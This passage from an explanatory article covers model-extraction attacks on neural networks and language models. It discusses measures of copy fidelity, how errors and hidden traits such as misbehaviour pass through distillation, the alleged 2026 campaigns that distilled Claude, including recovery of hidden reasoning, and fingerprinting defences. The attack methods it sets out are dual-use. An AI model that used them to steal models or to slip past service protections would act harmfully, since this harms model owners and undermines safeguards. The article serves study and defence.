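They also made the first label-only attack on a convolutional network with max pooling. A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights, called a kernel, at every position in an image, and max pooling keeps only the largest value in each small block of the result. Because every position uses the same kernel, the copier can recover it by combining creases from all over the image. The attack recovered the 2,550 kernel weights in LeNet-5's two convolutional layers to within 2⁻³⁶, using about 2.1 billion queries over 12.65 hours. It did not cover the fully connected layers, which hold most of the parameters in a standard LeNet-5,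 so it did not produce a working copy of the network.

Ito, Miura and Todo's later attack (2026), the one with over 98% agreement on random inputs, does produce complete copies from labels.

### How far this is from deployed models

The largest recoveries for which sizes are available are:

| Attack | What the service returns | Largest network recovered | Queries | Limits of the result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
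| Jagielski and colleagues | Logits | One hidden layer, 400,000 parameters | 4.8 million | 99.31% fidelity on test images |
| Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) | Logits | One hidden layer, 100,480 parameters | 3 million | Much smaller with two or three layers |
| Foerster and colleagues | Logits | Two hidden layers, 16,721 parameters | Not available (98 minutes) | Some signs need trial and error |
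| Liu and colleagues | Logits | Eight hidden layers, about 25,000 parameters | 930 million | No guarantee on 26% of inputs |
| Chen and colleagues (2026) | Labels | Two convolutional layers, 2,550 kernel weights | 2.1 billion | Rest of the network not recovered |

All these attacks assume that the copier knows the architecture and can send arbitrary inputs, and that the target computes with high precision, usually 64 bits.

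Deployed models are far larger. Jagielski and colleagues noted that by 2019 Google had trained a model with 340 million parameters, 850 times the size of the largest network in the table. The 7-billion-parameter language model that Yuan and colleagues tested is about 280,000 times the size of Liu and colleagues' deepest copy. Language models also contain operations, such as the softmax in their attention layers, that don't produce straight lines with kinks. They often run in 16-bit formats, whose rounding errors would hide the small differences that these methods measure.

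The number of queries would be a problem even for small models. At Google's 2016 price of $0.50 per 1,000 queries, the attack on the eight-layer network would cost about $465,000 and the one on LeNet-5 about $1 million. The LeNet-5 attack would also require a service that answered 46,000 queries a second for over 12 hours. Someone who only needed a network that reads handwritten digits could train one on public data for almost nothing.

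Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) did, however, recover part of a commercial language model in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. They attacked the last layer, which turns a list of *h* internal numbers into a score for each possible next word or word fragment. There may be tens of thousands of scores, but each is a weighted sum of the same *h* numbers. If a copier collects more than *h* complete lists of scores, only *h* of the lists will be independent, so counting the independent lists gives *h*. The lists also determine the layer's weights, up to an unknown linear transformation of the internal numbers.

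The researchers used an option that let customers make chosen words more likely, and reconstructed the scores from the probabilities that OpenAI's service returned. For less than $20, they recovered the last layers of two older models, and found that *h* was 1,024 for Ada and 2,048 for Babbage. They also found *h* for GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that recovering its last layer would cost less than $2,000. A recovered last layer can't answer queries without the earlier layers, which compute the internal numbers from the prompt.

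## What fidelity means for language models

The measures so far compare one fixed answer with another, but a language model can produce a different reply each time it receives the same prompt. It generates a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the service usually draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities.

Suppose a target model answers a question with A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. A perfect copy has the same probabilities, but the two models sample independently, so their answers match only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. A surrogate that always answers A matches the target 70% of the time. Counting matching answers therefore ranks the worse copy higher, as with the noisy service described earlier.

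The same problem affects measurements of inherited errors. If B is the wrong answer, the target and its perfect copy each give it on 30% of draws. When the target answers B, the copy also answers B only 30% of the time, so counting matching errors would give a perfect copy an inheritance rate of 30%. For sampled text, one has to compare how often each model gives each answer.

### Ways to compare two distributions of text

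A natural replacement for label agreement is 1 minus the total variation distance between the two models' answer distributions for a prompt, averaged over prompts. The perfect copy scores 1, and the surrogate that always answers A scores 0.7. If each model always gives the same answer to a given prompt, the distance is either 0 or 1, and the measure equals label agreement.

A tester can estimate the distance by counting when answers are short. Long replies are almost all unique, so even two sets drawn from the same model barely overlap, and the tester has to use one of several substitutes for counting.

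A tester who can see both models' probabilities can give the models the same partial text and compare their probabilities for the next token. A common measure is the KL divergence, KL(*P*‖*Q*) = Σ *P*(*v*) ln(*P*(*v*)/*Q*(*v*)), where *P* and *Q* are the two models' probabilities and the sum runs over all possible tokens *v*. The divergence between whole replies is the sum of the expected next-token divergences along replies drawn from *P*, so small differences add up. Even if two models shared their random draws and agreed on each token with 99% probability, they would write the same 200-token reply only 13% of the time. A copier can't use the KL divergence on a service that returns only text.

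A statistical test needs only samples. Gao, Liang and Guestrin proposed one in *Model Equality Testing* (2024), to check whether a company that claims to serve a particular model really does. The test compares replies within each model and between the two models. In the simplest version, which checks whether two answers are the same, the statistic is

(agreement within target) + (agreement within copy) − 2 × (agreement between them)

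For the perfect copy, this is 0.58 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.58 = 0. For the surrogate that always answers A, it is 0.58 + 1 − 2 × 0.70 = 0.18. The subtraction removes the second surrogate's advantage under plain matching. For longer replies, the researchers counted the positions where two replies match. The tester then works out how often chance would produce a difference as large as the observed one if all the replies came from one model. Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services offering Llama models, and 11 gave different distributions from the weights released by Meta, the models' developer.

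Such a test needs many prompts, because each one provides little information. If the target answers A to a prompt 70% of the time and the copy 60%, the difference is only about twice its standard error with 180 replies from each model. The test also doesn't measure how close a copy is. A copy may pass because the sample was too small, and with enough samples even a harmless rounding difference will make it fail.

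A third option is to score how similar two replies are in meaning. BERTScore matches each token in one reply with the most similar token in the other, using lists of numbers that a language model assigns to tokens in context. This gives credit for paraphrases, but it also gives "take 5 mg" and "take 50 mg" a high similarity score. If the prompts have short, checkable answers, such as the result of a sum, the tester can compare only those answers. That shows whether the models reach the same conclusions, including wrong ones, but it leaves out everything else about the replies.

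### Copies that solve the same problems in different words

*Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared six ways of copying a language model through a service that returns only text. The target was Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, with 70 billion parameters, and each surrogate started as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with 8 billion. Each attack had 1,000 queries. The researchers measured accuracy on six sets of questions with known answers. They measured fidelity on separate open-ended prompts with BERTScore, rescaled so that unrelated texts score about 0.

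| Attack | How it trains the surrogate | Accuracy | BERTScore |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SODA | Prefers the target's replies to the surrogate's own | 61.12% | 0.338 |
| SeqKD | Imitates the target's replies | 61.10% | 0.337 |
| Model Leeching | Imitates only the answers picked out of the replies | 61.05% | 0.073 |
| QEDKS | Imitates replies to generated and follow-up questions | 59.10% | 0.349 |
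| LoRD | Compares the target's replies with the surrogate's own, in rounds | 57.41% | 0.289 |
| GAD | Tries to fool a second model that tells the two apart | 55.80% | 0.148 |

QEDKS had the highest text similarity, though by too little to mean much, and only the fourth-highest accuracy. The gap between the two measures is clearer for Model Leeching. Its accuracy is within 0.1 points of the best, but its replies are barely more similar to the target's than unrelated text would be. This is probably because it discards most of each target reply before training, so the surrogate learns what to answer but not the target's writing style.

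More queries didn't reliably help. SeqKD surrogates trained with 10,000 queries were about as accurate as those trained with 100, but they were much less similar to the target and their output was more repetitive. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues trained a surrogate on paraphrases of the target's replies. Its BERTScore was 0.167, compared with 0.376 for a surrogate trained on the original wording, but the two were almost equally accurate (56.17% and 56.31%).

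Neither column in the table measures inherited errors. Similarity in phrasing doesn't show whether two models make the same mistakes. Several of the accuracy tests are multiple-choice, so one could calculate an inheritance rate by checking which wrong option each model chose. The surrogates also started out as capable models from the target's family, so some of their accuracy didn't come from the 1,000 queries.

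*On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, which found the weak link between performance and agreement mentioned earlier, tested students of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. It measured agreement on final answers and compared the students' reasoning with their teachers' using BLEU, a score based on how many short word sequences two texts share. On six sets of mathematics problems, the correlation between performance and BLEU ranged from −0.25 to 0.01. The correlation between performance and agreement on final answers was negative on all six sets and clearly different from zero on two (−0.63 and −0.37).

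"Performance" in these negative correlations probably means improvement through distillation. If it meant final accuracy, the correlations would be strange, because a student close to perfect accuracy has to agree with an accurate teacher. The paper also reports a correlation of −0.66 between performance and student size, which makes sense only if it means that larger students gain less. A student that was already good can agree with its teacher on most problems and gain little from training. I therefore wouldn't take these results as evidence that the most accurate students disagree most with their teachers. They support the more modest conclusion that distillation can improve a student's answers without making its reasoning much more like the teacher's.

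### A planted error

In *ErrOPD*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) planted a mistake in teacher models to find out when students adopt it. They gave the models eight items, such as products found by a shopping search, and asked for a list with a score for each. They trained the teachers partly on lists that stopped after the seventh item, until the teachers left out the eighth in 19 to 22% of sampled replies. The students left it out at most once in 808 replies.

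The study concerns on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own replies and the teacher's probabilities are used to correct every token. There are two ways to measure how far the student's next-token probabilities *s* are from the teacher's probabilities *t*:

- Forward KL is Σ *t*(*v*) ln(*t*(*v*)/*s*(*v*)), which weights each token by the teacher's probability.
- Reverse KL is Σ *s*(*v*) ln(*s*(*v*)/*t*(*v*)), which weights each token by the student's probability.

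Forward and reverse KL are both zero only when the student matches the teacher exactly, so in principle training with either gives the same result. They differ in speed when the student lacks a behaviour the teacher has. Suppose that after the seventh item the teacher ends the list with probability 0.2 and the student with probability 0.0007. Under forward KL, training pushes the student towards ending the list in proportion to the difference between the two probabilities. Under reverse KL, the push is also multiplied by the student's own tiny probability. Li and colleagues calculate that this push starts about 50 times weaker.

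After 42 training steps of 128 prompts each, the students' error rates had risen by these amounts, in percentage points:

| Student and teacher | Teacher's error rate | Reverse KL | Forward KL | Imitating the teacher's replies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B | 19.4% | Under 0.05 | 13.4 | 19.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B | 21.8% | 0 | 19.6 | 19.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, Qwen3.5-9B | 22.0% | −0.1 | 14.8 | 22.6 |
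| Olmo-3-7B, Olmo-3.1-32B | 20.8% | 0 | 23.4 | 20.0 |

The last column shows students after 71 steps of ordinary training on their teachers' replies. It matters most for extraction, because a copier who gets only text can't see the teacher's probabilities and will normally train this way. These students made the error about as often as their teachers did.

This looks better for a copier than the results for image classifiers, whose surrogates failed to reproduce many of the target's errors. However, an image classifier's mistakes are mostly scattered over unusual pictures that the copier may never query, while the planted error appeared in about a fifth of the teacher's replies. A copier can expect to pick up errors that occur regularly in the answers it collects, but this result is little evidence about rare ones.

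Li and colleagues also tested why the two KL directions differ. Reverse KL still transmitted far less even when its overall training steps were larger than those of forward KL. The researchers then strengthened the reverse-KL correction to the forward-KL level, without changing its direction, at the one decision that mattered, which was whether to end the list after the seventh item. Both pairs of models they tested this way then transmitted the error. The strength of the correction at that decision therefore seems to explain most of the difference.

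Training with reverse KL only delays some errors. After 210 steps, three of eight Qwen3 runs had acquired the error at about the teacher's rate. Qwen3 students that initially made the error in as few as 0.11% of replies acquired it within 42 steps. A student can also acquire an error while learning a common correction. One student often ran past the end of the list, and training it to stop in time also taught it to stop one item early in 9% of replies. Training with a teacher that lacked the planted error corrected the overrun without teaching the student to stop early.

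Evaluators of such students usually take the most probable token every time instead of sampling. This can hide the error, because a choice with a probability of 20% never appears when another choice is more probable. Qwen3 students evaluated this way produced almost only valid lists, even when they made the error as often as the teacher in sampled replies. If a service samples its answers, a fidelity test for it should also use sampling.

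The experiments cover errors that depend on a single token. With a ten-token error, a particular wrong item number, forward KL taught the student to stop writing the correct number but not to write the teacher's wrong one. The delay under reverse KL also depends on the training settings. In a mathematics experiment with about 57 times as much training, students adopted phrases from the teacher that they had never used before.

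### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student can also acquire a teacher's trait from text that has no visible connection to it. Cloud, Le and colleagues called this subliminal learning in a 2025 paper, which *Nature* published in 2026. In one experiment, they instructed a language model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They discarded any reply that contained anything but numbers, then trained a fresh copy of the same model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student said "owl" more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before the training. In another experiment, number sequences from a model trained to behave badly made the student give some harmful answers.

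The effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. The researchers proved a result that helps explain this. If the teacher is one small training step away from the student's starting weights, a small step of training on the teacher's outputs cannot move the student in the opposite direction, whatever the inputs are. In the image experiments described earlier, by contrast, giving student and teacher the same initial weights hardly helped. Those teachers had trained for a long time from random weights, whereas the owl-loving model was still very close to its base model.

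A copier's queries about one subject can therefore raise fidelity on another, but probably only if the surrogate starts from the target's base model. The copier can do this if a company has adapted a public model such as Llama and sells access to it, but not if the base model is secret.

The training method may also matter. Li and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Askin and colleagues, which found that reverse-KL on-policy distillation transmits hidden misbehaviour more strongly than ordinary training on the teacher's text. The opposite happened with the planted list error. Li and colleagues suggest that hidden misbehaviour may spread through decisions the student makes often, like the early ending that appeared with the corrected overrun.

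### The distillation campaigns of 2026

In February 2026, the AI developer Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of training their own models on the replies of its language model, Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) puts the total at over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, gives much larger figures:

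| Published | Accused | Exchanges | What the queries allegedly sought |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grades for answers, reworded political questions |
| February | Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Multi-step tasks with tools, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| February | MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and use of tools |
| September | Alibaba | Over 151 million (May to July) | Written-out reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |
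| September | Moonshot AI | Over 23 million (May to July) | Written-out reasoning |

In between, Anthropic sent US senators a letter about Alibaba. According to a Reuters report carried by Euronext, Anthropic alleged 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That period overlaps with the one in the September report, so adding the two figures could count some exchanges twice.

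If the allegations are accurate, the goal was almost certainly capability. The queries concentrated on a few valuable skills, whereas a copier who wanted fidelity would also need to know how Claude behaves elsewhere, including where it fails. Anthropic says that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria so that the grades could serve as rewards in training. A model trained on such rewards learns to write answers that Claude rates highly, which needn't be the answers Claude would give. DeepSeek also allegedly asked for politically acceptable versions of sensitive questions, probably to train its own models to steer away from censored topics, which would make them less like Claude.

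The MiniMax case supports the same conclusion. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its queries to it within 24 hours. Someone who wants the best available answers has reason to mix those of two targets, but a surrogate trained on the mixture would not be a faithful copy of either.

The attempts to obtain Claude's reasoning are the best evidence that the copiers sought fidelity. Alibaba allegedly added a fixed instruction to each query that made Claude write out its reasoning before answering. Anthropic also says that Moonshot and DeepSeek found a way to recover reasoning that the service was supposed to hide. A copier would need this text to match how Claude works through a problem, but would also need it to train a model that simply solves more problems, because worked solutions are better training material than bare answers. The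 benchmark and the distillation studies suggest that a student can learn to solve more problems without closely resembling its teacher.

Moonshot and DeepSeek also allegedly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude, returned Claude's replies under their own models' names, and kept some of the exchanges for training. Moonshot allegedly relayed almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. Real customers' requests are the ideal query distribution for someone stealing a model. Training on these exchanges would also give the copy good fidelity in ordinary use, but only as a by-product.

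Other accounts describe the same aim. Osmonbekov (2026), writing in *Fortune*, says Alibaba is accused of extracting capabilities to train competing systems at a fraction of the cost. In a February memo to a US congressional committee, quoted by TechInformed, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride on the capabilities" of American labs. These claims about what the companies wanted come from their accusers, although the types of query the accusers describe support them.

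### Do such copies keep the target's safeguards?

Anthropic argued in February that models built this way are "unlikely to retain" its safeguards, such as refusing to help develop biological weapons. In September it said more firmly that the safeguards do not transfer.

A refusal is part of the target's behaviour, so a digital twin of Claude would refuse whatever Claude refuses. The claim is therefore that the copies have low fidelity on dangerous requests, which is plausible if their makers wanted capability. Replies to coding questions contain few refusals for a surrogate to learn from, and a company that collected any could remove them before training. Some of Anthropic's protections are also outside the model, including bans on suspicious accounts and classifiers that screen requests. A surrogate could learn to imitate the classifiers only if the copier deliberately sent dangerous requests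 and trained the surrogate on the blocked replies.

Anthropic also claims that capabilities spread beyond the subjects of the queries. It says its own research found that a distilled model can help with dangerous biology or hacking even if the collected exchanges contain little about either. On this account, general reasoning carries over to new subjects but caution doesn't. Both can be true, because nearly every reply contains reasoning and few contain refusals. Subliminal learning shows that a trait can sometimes pass to another model without appearing in the replies, but the accused companies presumably don't have Claude's base model. *ErrOPD* doesn't show whether a rare good habit would spread the way errors do, because Li and colleagues planted only errors.

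A model that loses Claude's safeguards can still have others. The accused companies can train their own models to refuse, and DeepSeek's alleged interest in avoiding political topics suggests that they do train in restrictions. Researchers could test the claim by sending the same dangerous requests to Claude and to the accused companies' models, ideally including versions from before the alleged copying, and comparing how often each refuses.

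### Replies and criticism

CyberScoop could not immediately reach the three companies accused in February, and Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters in June.

Some commentators have questioned how much the accusations show. Techzine's *Distillation is a major issue for AI labs* notes that the Alibaba campaign may not have succeeded, because recent models can detect such queries and respond with deliberately unhelpful answers. The number of exchanges shows how much the accused companies tried to collect, but it is weak evidence of how good the resulting models are. Techzine also notes that in October 2024 OpenAI was encouraging developers to distil its models through its own service. Fortune (2026) mentions Anthropic's own $1.5 billion copyright settlement alongside the February accusation.

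Anthropic has a commercial interest in the matter, and when it made the February allegations it also called for stricter controls on exports of advanced chips to China. It says it identified the companies with high confidence from network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, confirmation by other firms in the industry. Outsiders cannot check most of that evidence.

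## Whether shared errors show that a model was copied

*A Systematic Review on Model Watermarking for Neural Networks* (Boenisch, 2020) describes a fidelity copy as one that makes the same errors as the original. An owner who finds these errors in a rival model may therefore suspect copying, but the two models may also share errors because they were trained on the same flawed data.

Shared errors show that a model was copied only if copies usually inherit those errors and unrelated models rarely make them. Let *q* be the inheritance rate, as before, and let *u* be the share of the target's errors for which an unrelated model gives the same wrong answer. If *u* is close to *q*, shared errors are almost no evidence of copying.

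### Weighing 20 errors

Suppose an owner queries a suspect model on 20 inputs that the target gets wrong, and the suspect gives the same wrong answer on 10 of them. If the 20 errors are independent, the evidence favours copying over no copying by a factor of

(*q*/*u*)¹⁰ × ((1 − *q*)/(1 − *u*))¹⁰

The first part accounts for the shared errors, and the second part accounts for the errors the suspect doesn't share. With *q* = 0.5 and *u* = 0.1, the factor is 5¹⁰ × 0.556¹⁰, or about 27,000 to 1.

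An unrelated model that answers 70% of four-option questions correctly would have an expected *u* of 0.1 if its errors were independent of the target's. It would be wrong on 30% of the questions the target gets wrong, and would pick the same wrong option on a third of those.

Language models don't err independently. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong:

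| Leaderboard | Models | Average agreement when both are wrong | Agreement if wrong choices were random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 42.3% | 12.7% |

Every pair of models on the HuggingFace leaderboard, and 97.5% of pairs on Helm, agreed more often than they would have by choosing answers at random. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more than others, but so did more accurate models, even when they had different developers and architectures.

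The same questions may also be hard for unrelated models. If an unrelated model is wrong on 58% of the questions the target gets wrong, instead of 30%, and picks the same wrong option on 60% of those, then *u*, the share of the target's errors it repeats, is 0.35. The same 10 shared errors out of 20 then favour copying by only about 2.6 to 1.

The probability that the suspect is a copy depends both on the factor used and on how likely copying was beforehand. Suppose the owner tests 1,000 rival models and expects one of them to be a copy. For a model that shares 10 of the 20 errors, the first factor gives odds of about 27 to 1 that it is a copy, and the second gives odds of about 390 to 1 that it is not.

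At *u* = 0.35, the owner would need about 217 errors, half of them shared, to get back to 27,000 to 1. But if *u* were really 0.40, the same 217 errors would favour copying by only about 80 to 1. The calculation also assumes that the errors are independent. If the original 20 errors were ten pairs of nearly identical pictures, the owner would really have ten pieces of evidence, and 27,000 to 1 would shrink to its square root, about 165 to 1.

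### Better models make more similar mistakes

Using CAPA, their chance-adjusted measure of similarity, Goel and colleagues also found that more accurate models make more similar errors. The full version of CAPA uses the probabilities that two models give to each option. For one question, the observed agreement is Σ *p*₁(*o*)*p*₂(*o*), summed over the options *o*, which is the chance that the models would give the same answer if each drew one at random from its own probabilities. The expected agreement uses the same formula as the label-only version described earlier, but with each model's average probability for the right option in place of its accuracy. CAPA combines observed and expected agreement as error consistency does, so 0 again means that the models agree only as often as independent models would.

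Goel and colleagues sorted 130 language models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group, leaving out pairs from the same developer. More accurate models were more similar to each other, and the difficulty of the questions explained little of this trend. The trend makes it harder for owners to prove copying, because the models most worth copying make few errors, and their competitors are likely to share a larger proportion of them.

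Models from different developers may still be related, since two companies may have trained on the outputs of the same third model. An owner who estimates *u* from such models may set it too high and miss real copies. Using older, weaker models may make the estimate too low, which could lead the owner to accuse innocent developers.

CAPA needs care as a test for copying because its probabilistic version can give a perfect copy a low score. Suppose a target gives the right option a probability of 0.7 and each of three wrong options 0.1, on every question. A perfect copy's observed agreement with the target is 0.7² + 3 × 0.1² = 0.52. The expected agreement is also 0.52, so CAPA is 0. The label-only version gives a perfect copy a score of 1.

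Even extreme agreement is hard to interpret. On Helm, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 were both wrong on about 22% of the questions, or roughly 3,100, and chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of them, all but about four. *Correlated Errors* reports no known public statement of a link between the two. Hard questions alone can hardly explain a figure so far above the average of 60%, but a shared base model, a licence or a mistake in the leaderboard's records could explain it just as well as extraction. Shared errors also don't show which of two models came first.

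### Finding errors that only copies make

An owner can search for errors that separate copies from unrelated models, rather than rely on the target's natural errors. A fingerprint is a set of inputs that identifies a model in this way. In *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples*, Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum (2019) looked for "conferrable" adversarial examples, which the target and its copies mislabel in the same way but unrelated models do not.

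To find them, the owner first trains 18 surrogates on the target's answers and 18 unrelated models on the true labels. The owner then alters ordinary pictures slightly, step by step, to make the surrogates favour a wrong label that the unrelated models don't. Each altered picture gets a score:

conferrability = (share of surrogates giving the label) × (1 − share of unrelated models giving it)

Lukas and colleagues kept a picture only if its score was at least 0.95. With 18 models in each group, a single exception lowers the score to 17/18, or 0.944. A picture therefore qualifies only if all the surrogates and none of the unrelated models give it that label.

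The separation between surrogates and unrelated models was much weaker for models not used in the search. With the smallest alterations tested, unseen surrogates of a CIFAR-10 classifier gave the target's wrong label 85% of the time, and unseen unrelated models gave it 42% of the time. Larger alterations raised these figures to 98% and 75%. Lukas and colleagues suggest that unrelated models share the target's errors partly because some classes are similar, so a model that misclassifies a cat will probably call it a dog. Training on the same dataset also made unrelated models share more of the target's weaknesses.

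An owner may still be able to tell the two groups apart by counting matches over 100 pictures. On ten unseen surrogate and unrelated models, the method had an AUC of 1.0. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen copy scores higher than a randomly chosen unrelated model, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. An earlier method, IPGuard, which uses inputs close to the target's decision boundary, scored 0.63. But ten models are too few to support an accusation of theft. Even if a test correctly classifies ten out of ten unrelated models, its true rate of false accusations could be as high as 26% (at 95% confidence).

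The fingerprint survived several extraction methods, including that of Jagielski and colleagues. It failed against adversarial training, in which the copier trains the surrogate on altered pictures so that it resists them. Matches fell to 15%, below the 75% that Lukas and colleagues required to accuse someone of copying at that size of alteration. The surrogate was still as accurate as the target, classifying 89.75% of test images correctly compared with the target's 89.30%. Starting from a model already trained on other photographs also removed the fingerprint, if the copier had CIFAR-10 images to query the target with.

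### How fingerprints have held up

Recent proposals still use the same basic test. In *IrisFP* (2026), the owner keeps a set of adversarial examples secret, queries the suspect model on them and calls the model a copy if the number of matches exceeds a threshold. Conferrable examples, however, take a lot of computation to generate. *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks Globally via Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) notes that this can involve training up to 30 models, and Lukas and colleagues trained 36.

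Some evaluations also make it too easy to tell copies from unrelated models. According to *Queries, Representation & Detection* (2024), the unrelated models in fingerprinting benchmarks may have been trained on a different dataset. A real dispute is more likely to involve a competitor who trained a model on similar data for the same task, so that model shares more of the target's errors.

Setting the threshold is another problem. Boenisch points out that a test that accuses every model would catch every copy but also accuse many honest developers. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, reimplemented the conferrable fingerprint and measured the range within which a judge could set the threshold. They also tested a dishonest accuser, who skips the step that makes unrelated models disagree and so produces errors that nearly every model shares.

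| Task | Highest match for an unrelated model | Lowest match for a copy | Unrelated models' match with a dishonest fingerprint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 28% | 87% | 94–99% |
| Ten ImageNet classes | 14% | 46% | 73–94% |
| Faces | 21% | 36% | 68% |

When the accuser is honest, the gap is wide on CIFAR-10 but narrow on faces. The gaps would probably be smaller for real thefts, because the researchers made these copies by training the target itself further on its own answers, whereas a copier who can only send queries doesn't start with the target's weights.

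The last column shows that a dishonest accuser can beat even the strictest threshold for this fingerprint. The accuser fixed the evidence before the suspect model existed and knew nothing about its design. In the test on faces, the suspect was Amazon's commercial Rekognition service.

A judge can guard against this by training several unrelated models and rejecting any fingerprint that identifies them all as copies. This measures *u* for the accuser's chosen errors instead of trusting the accuser's figure. *FIT-Print* (2025) attributes the weakness to untargeted fingerprints, which let the accuser use whatever wrong label an altered input produces, and proposes targeted ones. Targeted fingerprints make false claims harder but may not rule them out. When Liu, Zhang and colleagues attacked two other schemes that require particular wrong labels, unrelated CIFAR-10 models still matched 69 to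 100% of the time.

An owner can also plant errors in advance, a technique called watermarking. One scheme, DAWN, gives wrong answers to a small fraction of queries, so that a surrogate trained on those answers learns errors that other models are unlikely to make. In Liu, Zhang and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, unrelated models matched at most 1% of these wrong answers, while copies matched at least 76%. However, honest customers also get some wrong answers, and a dishonest accuser could fake this kind of evidence too.

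### A lineage test that ranked copies last

The benchmark of language-model extraction described in the previous section includes a test called DuFFin, which tries to establish whether one model derives from another. Liu, Zhao and colleagues gave 508 multiple-choice questions to the target, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, and to seven smaller models. Three were surrogates trained with 1,000 queries each, and the researchers treated the other four as unrelated. The score is the share of questions on which a model chose the target's answer:

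| Model | Role in the test | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Unrelated | 70.5% |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | Unrelated | 54.7% |
| QEDKS surrogate | Copy | 46.7% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Unrelated | 36.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Unrelated (the surrogates' starting point) | 27.8% |
| SODA surrogate | Copy | 25.4% |
| SeqKD surrogate | Copy | 25.2% |

The copy scored higher than the unrelated model in only two of the 12 possible pairs, so the AUC was 0.167. The highest scorer was a model from the target's own family, so an owner relying on the scores would have accused that model.

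That model is a questionable example of an unrelated one, since the same developer made it and may have trained it on similar data, but leaving it out raises the AUC only to 0.22. The more basic problem is that two of the copies scored no higher than the model they started from. After a thousand queries, they had apparently learned very little about how the target answers these questions, so the test had almost nothing to detect.

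DuFFin also counts shared right answers, which favours any model that answers the questions well. A test restricted to the target's errors might do better, but the benchmark doesn't report one. The result comes from only seven models and one target, so it shows that DuFFin can fail badly but not how often.

The same benchmark tested Radioactivity, a method that plants a statistical pattern in the target's replies and later checks a suspect model for it. A QEDKS surrogate trained on marked replies gave a *p*-value of about 0.000000025, which would normally make chance an extremely unlikely explanation. But a surrogate trained the same way on unmarked replies gave practically the same value, so the calculation must have relied on a wrong assumption about how unmarked models write. The 27,000 to 1 figure could mislead in the same way, because it depends on *u* being 0.1.

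### When the errors are missing

Suppose the suspect shares only 2 of the 20 errors. With *q* = 0.5 and *u* = 0.1, this result favours no copying by about 1,600 to 1. Setting *q* to 0.5 assumes that a copy inherits half of the target's errors, but a thief who wants an accurate model has good reason to remove them. If the copy inherits only 15% of the errors, the same result favours no copying by just 1.2 to 1.

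A copier can lower *q* without trying to hide anything. Extraction by training fails to copy many of the target's errors, and using true labels for part of the data corrects others. Lukas and colleagues found that surrogates matched fewer fingerprints as the copier replaced more of the target's answers with true labels, but the fingerprint still worked when half of the labels were true.

A lack of shared errors is therefore good evidence that a suspect model isn't a faithful copy, but weak evidence that it wasn't stolen. Its maker could have trained it entirely on the target's answers even if it shares none of the target's errors. To prove such training, the target's owner would need other evidence, such as records of the queries.
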